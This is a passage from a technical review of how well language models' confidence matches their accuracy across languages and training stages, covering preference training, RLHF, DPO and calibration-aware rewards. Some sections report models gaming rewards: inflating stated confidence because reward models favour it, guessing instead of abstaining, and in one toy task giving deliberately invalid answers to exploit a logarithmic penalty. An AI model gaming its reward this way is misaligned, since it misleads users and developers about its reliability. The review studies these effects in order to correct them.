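The head did about as well in the other languages as in English. Shelmanov gave a reason in *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work. A detector that reads activations tends to memorise which topics the model handles well, whereas the signs of hallucination in attention may be similar across languages. The Chinese results fit this explanation, because SAPLMA, which reads activations, did worse than an untrained signal, while the simple probe on the lookback ratio, which uses attention, did not.

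MBZUAI describes the head as better than "other systems" by 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. Those figures are percentage-point gains over the best untrained signal. The gain over the lookback probe was 5 points in German, 6 in Chinese and none in Russian.

Each test had only 100 prompts, all about biographies, so the task stayed the same across languages. Uncertainty heads did poorly in ProbeDrift, where Stacey and colleagues changed the dataset.

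### Confidence stated in seven languages

People who use a chatbot see its words but not its activations. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They asked 23 versions of open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. They recorded four signals from each model: the probability of the letter it chose, agreement among ten samples, a stated percentage, and a hedge such as "possibly".

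The letter probability was the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement among samples, hedges and stated percentages. When the researchers removed the answer options and let five models answer freely, the order of the two signals they retested reversed. The average token probability had an ECE of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges. Neither was much use for ranking answers, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56.

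Those low AUROCs may be due more to the questions than to the signals. Many multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options. When Kyriakou and colleagues converted Global-MMLU to free answers, they discarded about 70% of the questions for this reason, and the length-normalised probability then had an AUROC of at least 0.70 in every language. Terranova and colleagues do not describe filtering out such questions.

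Instruction tuning generally made internal signals, such as letter probabilities and agreement among samples, better at ranking but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges, which Terranova and colleagues attribute to the tuned models being better at following instructions and producing the requested format. An operator who chose a signal by testing a base model could therefore choose the wrong one for the chat version.

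English had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), significantly lower than every other language except French. This is partly because the models were more accurate in English, and accurate models tend to be better calibrated. But language still predicted ECE in a regression that controlled for accuracy, so the error rate alone isn't enough to correct a detector's percentages for a new language.

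### How native speakers read a hedge

Researchers must turn a hedge into a number before they can measure its calibration, and the right number may differ between languages. Terranova and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to write answers at several levels of confidence in each language. About ten native speakers per language then read 80 of these answers and, for each one, gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that the wording implied. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to these ranges and scored new hedges by their similarity to the rated ones.

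Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than others to the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. Averaged over all answers, the range was 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Speakers of the same language also disagreed. Some Japanese readers took a double hedge, roughly "I can't say for sure, but it may be A", to mean almost no confidence, while others took it to mean low to moderate confidence.

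Speakers of different languages rated different sentences, which weakens the comparison between languages. GPT-5 mini's cautious Italian may simply have been less cautious than its cautious Japanese. The quality check could also have hidden real differences. It excluded anyone who gave a "high-certainty" answer a minimum below 40%, or a "low-certainty" one a maximum above 60%, which removed three of the ten Hindi speakers but none of the English speakers. Even so, a table that matches hedges to percentages for English readers would be a poor guide to how Japanese readers understand a chatbot.

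### Where English has an advantage

Language models were already better calibrated in English before today's chatbots. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) trained five multilingual models to answer questions in English and tested them in twelve languages. The average expected calibration error was 0.07 in English and 0.18 in the other eleven languages. The error was higher for languages whose syntax differs more from English, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.77 depending on the model, and generally lower for languages with more pretraining text.

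*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested token probabilities, P(True) and stated percentages, and found that ranking varied much less across languages than calibration did. For GPT-3.5, averaged over the three signals and four question sets, ranking (AUROC) was between 0.68 and 0.71 in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. Calibration error (ECE) was 0.23 in English, about 0.30 in Chinese, Japanese and French, and 0.41 in Thai. The pattern was less regular for Llama-3.1-8B, which was as well calibrated in French as in English.

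In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found a large gap in ranking. They gave multiple-choice questions to models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight families and used the probability of the chosen option as the signal. For Llama 3, AUROC was 0.80 in English but averaged 0.64 across 14 other languages.

Lucky guesses could account for much of the difference between these results. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and no uncertainty signal can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Llama 3 was right on 61% of the questions in English and 41% in the other languages. If each of its answers was either reliably correct or a random guess, about 21% of its right answers in English were guesses, compared with 47% in the other languages. A signal that perfectly separated guesses from other answers would then have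 an AUROC of 0.89 in English and 0.77 in the other languages. Most of Xue and colleagues' questions had no options, so guesses would rarely have been right. However, Terranova and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy and AUROC in their own multiple-choice tests, so guessing may be only part of the explanation.

The best language for a question can also depend on its subject. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions about the culture, history and geography of places where each of their five languages is spoken. Llama-3.1-8B generally did best when the question was in the matching language, such as Japanese for a question about Japan. The effect was clearest for token probabilities. When the researchers had the model identify the relevant language and answer in it, accuracy rose to 79%, from 78% with the best single language, and ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.10. The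 gains are small, but English is evidently not always the best language for a reliable answer.

### Choosing a layer for each language

Calibration in other languages improves if the confidence comes from an earlier layer than the last. Zhou and colleagues applied the model's output matrix $W$ to the activations of every layer, as if the model had stopped there:

$$\mathbf p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf h_\ell)$$

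The confidence at layer $\ell$ is the probability that $\mathbf p_\ell$ gives to the model's final answer. The answer is the same at every layer, so accuracy doesn't change. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then worsened. Zhou and colleagues suggest that English-centred training adapts the last layers to English output, which worsens calibration in other languages. They did not test this directly by changing the training.

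The LACE method uses a set of labelled questions in each language to find the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer in that language, then averages those layers' probabilities. The table gives results on MMMLU, a professionally translated version of MMLU, averaged over 15 languages including English.

| Model | ECE, last layer | ECE, LACE | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
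| Llama 3 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Aya | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

A simpler correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Yang and colleagues used it to reduce the average ECE of mBERT, an older model, from 0.16 to 0.06. It also helped in languages that were missing from the data used to fit the temperature. Zhou and colleagues used a single temperature for all languages, which reduced Aya's ECE from 0.24 to 0.15 but slightly raised Llama 3's. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language, so one temperature could correct much of the error. Llama 3 was well calibrated in English but underconfident on average in the other languages.

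LACE had an advantage in this comparison because it used labels from each language separately. Correcting the last layer separately for each language might have closed some of the gap. LACE was also less effective on open questions. On MKQA, it lowered Llama 3's ECE from 0.26 to 0.21 in languages other than English and raised it from 0.16 to 0.18 in English. An operator with labels could keep using the last layer for English.

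Some of the original calibration figures for Llama 3 look doubtful. Its ECE was 0.05 in English and averaged 0.23 in the other languages, but that average includes a Chinese ECE of 0.42, reported alongside a Brier score of 0.20. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, which is 0.18 here. The remaining 0.02 has to cover the error from failing to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese AUROC of 0.51, close to chance. The size of Llama's gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is more secure because seven of the eight model families were better calibrated in English. The exception, Olmo 3, was poorly calibrated in every language, and Qwen3's gap was less than 0.02.

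### Low-resource languages and uncertain labels

Languages with the fewest labels are also the least tested. Kyriakou and colleagues tested six languages, Shelmanov and colleagues four and Terranova and colleagues seven, all with plenty of text online. Zhou and colleagues used Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages. For Llama 3, languages with less text on the web tended to have worse Brier scores and lower AUROCs, with rank correlations of −0.59 and 0.66. But that experiment used only the model's own probabilities. None of these experiments applied a trained probe or uncertainty head to a language with less text online, such as Yoruba or Swahili, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect their probe to do worse in such languages.

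Translated tests allow results to be compared across languages, but their questions mostly reflect what English speakers wanted to know. Translation can also change a question's meaning. Xue and colleagues translated their questions with GPT-4, compared the five language versions in pairs, and dropped questions whose meaning differed in more than two of the ten pairs. This removed 38% of the TriviaQA questions but only one of 1,319 mathematics problems. Linguists then approved at least 94% of a sample in every language. The remaining questions are reliable, but they are the ones that translate easily, so ordinary questions might show larger differences between languages.

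The model that grades the answers may be less reliable outside English. Kyriakou and colleagues asked two native speakers per language to check 50 answers that GPT-4.1 models had graded. The graders rarely accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the right ones in English, 20% to 25% in French, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and 38% in Japanese. If the same error rates held throughout MKQA, Qwen's accuracy in Japanese would be about 17% instead of 12%. The samples contained too few right answers to estimate these rates precisely. On Global-MMLU, the grader also differed by language, with GPT-4.1 grading French and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini grading the other five. The two agreed on 94% of a set of French answers, but the researchers did not compare them in the other languages.

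## Calibration before and after preference training

Further training can change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, even if the subject, task and language stay the same. The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Both group answer options from the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, by the probability GPT-4 gave them, and show how often the options in each group were right. The base model's probabilities almost matched these frequencies, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this report a notable exception to developers' silence on calibration.

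An ECE of 0.074 is lower than many of the values in earlier sections, possibly because the plots count all four options of each question, including the three the model rejected. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 95% and is right 80% of the time. The gap for chosen options is 0.15. The three rejected options share the other 5% of the probability, and one of them is right 20% of the time, so the gap for each averages only 0.05. The average gap over all four options is 0.075. If OpenAI computed its figures from the plotted points, the error for GPT-4's chosen answers may therefore have been about 0.15. The plots also compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they can't show which stage made calibration worse.

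### Repair by temperature

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect a year earlier in an assistant that Anthropic trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated on three tests, but a single correction largely repaired all three. This was temperature scaling with a temperature $T$ of 2.5, which replaces each probability $p_i$ with

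$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For a question with four options, the correction could look like this:

| Option | Probability from the tuned model | After $T=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 57% |
| B | 6% | 19% |
| C | 3% | 15% |
| D | 1% | 9% |

The model still chooses A, so its accuracy stays the same. If it is right on 57% of such questions, the correction has removed its overconfidence.

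Adjusting the temperature can slightly change how the signal ranks answers to different questions. Suppose one question has 60% on the top option and the rest split evenly among the other three, while another has 58% on one option and 42% on a second. At a temperature of 2.5, the 60% becomes 38% and the 58% becomes about 50%, so the order reverses. The order usually stays the same, though, so if adjusting the temperature restores calibration, that implies training left most of the information in the probabilities intact.

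The mathematics of RLHF suggests why one number might be enough. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The ideal result for a reward $r$ is then

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of the starting probability, $r=c\log\pi_0$, this becomes $\pi_0$ raised to the power $1+c/\beta$. A temperature of $1+c/\beta$ reverses the change exactly. If the reward also depends on other things, such as tone, a single temperature can't fully reverse it. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

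The temperature correction also doesn't carry over directly to free text. If the intended next token has a probability of 95% and fifty others have 0.1% each, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the intended token's probability to 24%, and the model soon writes nonsense. An operator could instead sample normally, group the answers by meaning, and apply the correction to each group's share. But if the tuned model gives the same answer every time, that answer's share is 100%, and the correction can't lower it.

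### How next-token training produces calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) gives the best available explanation for the difference between base and tuned models. Its confidence signal is close to the self-consistency score and is computed by sampling 50 answers and grouping them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Canberra", the confidence is 70%. In a calibrated model, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

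It isn't obvious that a base model should have this property, since its training only rewards the prediction of the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument starts from a model that lacks it. Suppose that on questions with 70% agreement, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its training loss by a simple rule: whenever agreement is 70%, make every wording of the most common answer less likely, until agreement is 60%. The part of the loss that depends on this choice falls from

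$$-(0.6\ln0.7+0.4\ln0.3)=0.696$$

to

$$-(0.6\ln0.6+0.4\ln0.4)=0.673$$

More generally, such a rule replaces the probability of each wording $z$ of the most common answer with

$$p'(z\mid x)\propto p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)}$$

where $c$ is the confidence and $\tau$ is any function of it with values between −1 and 1. Other answers change only through the rescaling to a total of 1. In the example, $e^{\tau}$ is 0.64. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no rule of this kind lowers its loss.

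The argument next assumes that next-token training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. A proof of a related, weaker claim supports this assumption, but there is no proof for real language models. The assumption fits common practice, because developers monitor the loss on text outside the training data and stop before it starts to rise. Image classifiers are often trained past that point because their developers care about accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues think this explains why some image classifiers are severely overconfident.

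The improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answers before it writes them, because it has to change their probabilities one token at a time. Let $g_t$ be the chance that an answer beginning with token $t$ will end up meaning the most common answer. The rule changes the probability of that first token to

$$p'(t)\propto p(t)\,\bigl(1-g_t+g_t\,e^{\tau}\bigr)$$

With $e^{\tau}=0.64$, the weight of "Canberra" is multiplied by 0.64 and that of "Sydney" by 1. "The" could begin a sentence about either city. If 70% of the answers that begin with "The" end in Canberra, the weight of "The" is multiplied by 0.75. To apply the rule, the model must therefore carry information about how likely each beginning is to lead to each answer, but it doesn't need information about which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these chances, a small additional circuit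 can compute the new token probabilities.

Training on a reward creates no pressure toward calibration. Suppose a model answers A in 70% of samples and B in 30%, on questions where the reward model prefers A 60% of the time. If the preferred answer earns 1 and the other earns nothing, the average reward is

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4=0.54$$

A model that always answers A receives a reward of 0.60. Next-token training on the same questions would settle at 60% agreement, whereas the reward keeps increasing until agreement reaches 100%. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the model shifts toward 100%.

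Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a cross-entropy loss too, but that loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Minimising it doesn't require the model to produce answers as often as they appear in the training text. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models and possibly for supervised instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token loss. It makes no prediction for RLHF or DPO, which could in principle leave a model well calibrated.

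### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on open-weight Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics sets and two factual sets. One of the factual sets, SimpleQA, contains questions selected to be hard for GPT-4-class models. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for the answer as a single word or phrase, as a full sentence or, in mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning.

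Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated if its samples disagree on most questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improves with size, but they measured the probabilities of multiple-choice options.

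If a base model is calibrated, an answer that appears in nearly all its samples is nearly always right. Mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, which no sampling method can detect, must therefore be rare among such answers. Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions where the training text is misleading, as on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. This agrees with the effect of instruction tuning that Terranova and colleagues saw in seven languages. The developers had tuned the models in different ways, some of which included rewards for checkable answers, so this result alone doesn't show that preference training caused the miscalibration.

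A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B separates the training stages more clearly. The versions were the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this pattern, but the result comes from a single model family and one choice of training data for each stage.

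### Damage from step-by-step reasoning

Even without further training, base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts often gave other answers. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 make various mistakes, the confidence is 60%, although the most common answer is right on nearly every such question. A detector that flags answers with less than 70% agreement would flag many correct ones.

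The theory explains this by its requirement that the model be able to predict its own answer. Reasoning helps because it leads to answers that the model could not have given immediately, so before the first token the model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. The same base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder mathematics set, so an operator can't assume the error always goes in one direction.

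Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly by training a small adapter on each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to produce the model's usual final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. When the adapter closely matched the distribution of answers, the original model tended to be well calibrated. Most of the poor matches were runs with reasoning, so the correlation may partly reflect some other difference between reasoning and direct answers.

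Training the adapter requires samples from the model but no labeled answers, so an operator could use it to get some warning of miscalibration on a new subject, provided the model is a base model. For a tuned model, a predictable answer is little evidence of a correct one, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer is also perfectly predictable.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

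The theory concerns agreement among samples, not the confidence a model states in words. Preference training can distort stated confidence more directly, because the reward model scores the text that contains it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with pairs of responses from an existing benchmark for reward models. They made two copies of a response and added "Confidence:" to each, followed by a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher number a higher score, both for good responses and for those the benchmark marks as the worse of a pair. When the worse response had the high number and the better one had the low number, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did without the numbers.

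A model trained on such rewards can get a higher reward by stating high confidence in everything. Leng and colleagues tested two models before and after preference training, one trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and the other with DPO. On common-sense questions, both gave a range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly very high ones afterwards.

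Leng and colleagues' ECE results are less clear. They write that PPO worsened calibration compared with the supervised model it started from, but for Llama-3-8B, the ECE of stated confidence fell in nine of twelve comparisons. The next table shows six of the results. PPO-C is one of their proposed corrections. The last column gives the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is an upper limit on the average stated confidence. The average equals this sum if the model is overconfident at every level it states.

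| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with reasoning, supervised model | 55% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 98.5% |
| Mathematics with reasoning, after PPO | 74% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 99.6% |
| Mathematics with reasoning, after PPO-C | 76% | 0.15 | 0.56 | 91.8% |
| Common sense, supervised model | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 92.6% |
| Common sense, after PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 93.7% |
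| Common sense, after PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 81.6% |

In mathematics, the supervised model's stated confidence was apparently already close to 100% on nearly every problem. After PPO it was probably slightly higher, but the model also solved many more problems, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. Confidence was almost useless for finding errors both before and after PPO, with an AUROC just above chance. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same effect in its own experiments, where reinforcement learning narrowed the gap by raising accuracy, without correcting the confidence. An operator who watches only ECE could mistake this for an improvement in calibration.

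Leng and colleagues' first correction, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training in which it learns to prefer high stated confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the stated confidence $s$, lets the reward model score the remaining answer as $\hat r$, and compares this score with a running average $\bar r$:

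$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

If the average is 0.4, an answer that scores 1 receives a reward of 1.48 with a stated confidence of 90% and 0.52 with 10%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.32 with 90% and 0.32 with 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for answers that score above the average.

PPO-C cut the ECE on common-sense questions from 0.17 to 0.05, but AUROC stayed at 0.58. The model seems mainly to have lowered its stated confidence toward its average accuracy, which is enough for a low ECE. Both corrections also treat high-scoring answers as correct. Reward models can give high scores to well-written wrong answers, and neither correction would then teach the model to lower its confidence in them.

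A version for DPO improved ranking more. Leng and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on the same additional preference pairs with and without a term for stated confidence. On mathematics with reasoning, the term lowered ECE from 0.35 to 0.19 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.72. On science questions without reasoning, it raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.72, but ECE also rose, from 0.01 to 0.10. A developer choosing by ECE on the science questions would therefore have rejected the model whose stated confidence was much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

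### Evidence against supervised tuning

In an earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, while RLHF on top of it caused no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data. They followed Meta's LLaMA 7B through both stages and measured the probability it gave to a single token in three tasks: continuing ordinary text, completing a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing an option on MMLU.

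How much supervised tuning harmed calibration depended on the data and the training method. Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 examples, did the most harm. OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, did less, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its greater variety. More passes through the same data usually made calibration worse. Training only small LoRA adjustments instead of all the weights did much less harm. On MMLU, one pass through OpenAssistant, or through Alpaca with LoRA, improved calibration, possibly because the model had learned to follow the instructions.

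These results contradict the theory less than they seem to. Next-token training calibrates a model on text like its training text, but Zhu and colleagues tuned the model on chatbot-style responses and tested it on ordinary prose, Wikipedia and examinations. A model trained to imitate the narrow style of Alpaca may well be overconfident about the next word in a Wikipedia passage. Repeated passes through a small dataset also break the assumption that training stops before the loss on new text rises. Supervised tuning can then produce overconfidence for the same reason that long training does in image classifiers.

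*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that supervised tuning alone can harm calibration. It also found that label smoothing, which trains the model toward slightly less than full certainty, reduces calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

RLHF may have had little effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment because it changed the model so little. They used LoRA for this stage too, and their results show that LoRA limits the damage supervised tuning does to calibration. They also started from the model trained for three passes on Alpaca, the most harmful of their supervised treatments. If its probabilities were already too extreme, there was less room for RLHF to make them worse. The experiment therefore shows that a light round of RLHF need not add to existing damage, but it didn't test what a heavier round would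 do to a well-calibrated supervised model.

The two studies also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of a single token, which in ordinary text depends on wording as well as content. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often sampled answers agree in meaning, regardless of wording. Supervised tuning changes how a model phrases things, so it could make single-token probabilities overconfident with little effect on that agreement. This can't explain the harm to calibration on MMLU, where the token is an option's letter and doesn't depend on wording.

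More recent evidence suggests that both stages can contribute. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors in successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, with answers of about three tokens at every stage:

| Version | Confident errors | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 0.28% |
| After supervised tuning | 258 | 1.16% |
| After DPO | 621 | 2.79% |

Supervised tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors, but DPO added more of them in absolute terms. First-token probabilities also became more extreme at each stage. These counts don't measure overall calibration, because a model that gives more confident answers can make more confident errors even if most of those answers are right.

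*Know When You're Wrong* comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective because it trained Qwen3-4B on the same data separately with supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. The supervised version had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.88. The reinforcement learning version had an AUROC of 0.81 but was not well calibrated, and the DPO version was similar. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the supervised result also shows that later supervised training can restore calibration.

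That supervised training differed greatly from Alpaca, however. The data covered all seven benchmarks used in the test and included examples in which the model judged its own answers. For mathematics and trivia, *Know When You're Wrong* used the model's own correct responses as training examples. Supervised tuning seems to improve calibration when its data resemble the later questions and teach the model to assess its answers, and to harm it when a small, uniform dataset shifts the model away from the text it will later face. A developer therefore can't infer the effect from the name of the training stage. Testing single-token probabilities and agreement in meaning on the same questions, after each training stage of one model, would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of signal.

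## Calibration after reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model was, so a wrong guess is not penalised. RLVR also has no reward model that could favour confident wording.

### The payoff from guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both mistakes and abstentions, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. For example, a model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give some, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair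 answer that contains a hallucination.

Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on those 40 questions and scores 60. The second guesses and, on average, scores 70 and makes 30 false statements. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the second model higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Tests do influence which models developers prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) builds the same scoring rule into training.

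Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target $t$ in its instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then scores on average

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2, so the model should abstain in the second case.

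### Confidence growth during training

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03 (variance from 0.006 to about 0.001), so most answers had nearly the same confidence.

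Whether this is worse calibration depends on the signal and the measure. The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Positive calibration error (PCE) counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before training | 49% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Token probability, after training | 60% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
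| Stated confidence, before training | 46% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 57% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence because the model became more accurate. PCE rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. PCE sometimes exceeds ECE in the results, which the paper's formula doesn't allow, so the reported values are probably averages over the overconfident answers alone. The clearest damage is that both signals became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After training, stated confidence did this little better than chance.

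### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence matters. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

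$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average under plain RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

In general, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns on average

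$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so doing so gives the highest expected reward for any given answer. That reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every penalty that rewards honesty has this second property. A logarithmic penalty would add $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ to the reward for a wrong one. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, would then earn −0.27 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. Being wrong on purpose would earn more whenever the model's chance of being right was below about 65%. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward would remove it, because the penalty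 for being right at very low confidence has no upper limit. The squared penalty is never more than 1, so the reward of 1 for a right answer always covers it.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task. A model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, which resulted in an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of 0%. With the squared penalty, ECE was 0.02 and accuracy was 34%. The logarithmic version did not collapse on real questions, where its accuracy was 60%, compared with 62% for the squared version. Removing the reward for correctness did cause a collapse on real questions, even with the squared penalty.

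### From HotpotQA to six other question sets

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

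RLCR was compared with several ways of getting a confidence score for a model trained by plain RLVR. One was a separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that read the question and the response and predicted whether the answer was right. Another was a linear probe on the final layer.

| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
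| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model apparently stated a confidence near 100% for almost every answer, since its accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on both HotpotQA and the other sets. Training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 40% to 63%, which lowered ECE there. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and ended at 54%, so the higher confidence made calibration worse.

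Every confidence score fitted to HotpotQA lost calibration on the other datasets. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for RLCR, from 0.07 to 0.24 for the classifier and from 0.10 to 0.38 for the probe. RLCR still ranked answers almost as well, with AUROC falling only from 0.69 to 0.68. An operator could therefore use its confidence to choose which answers to check first, but the percentages are unreliable on a new subject.

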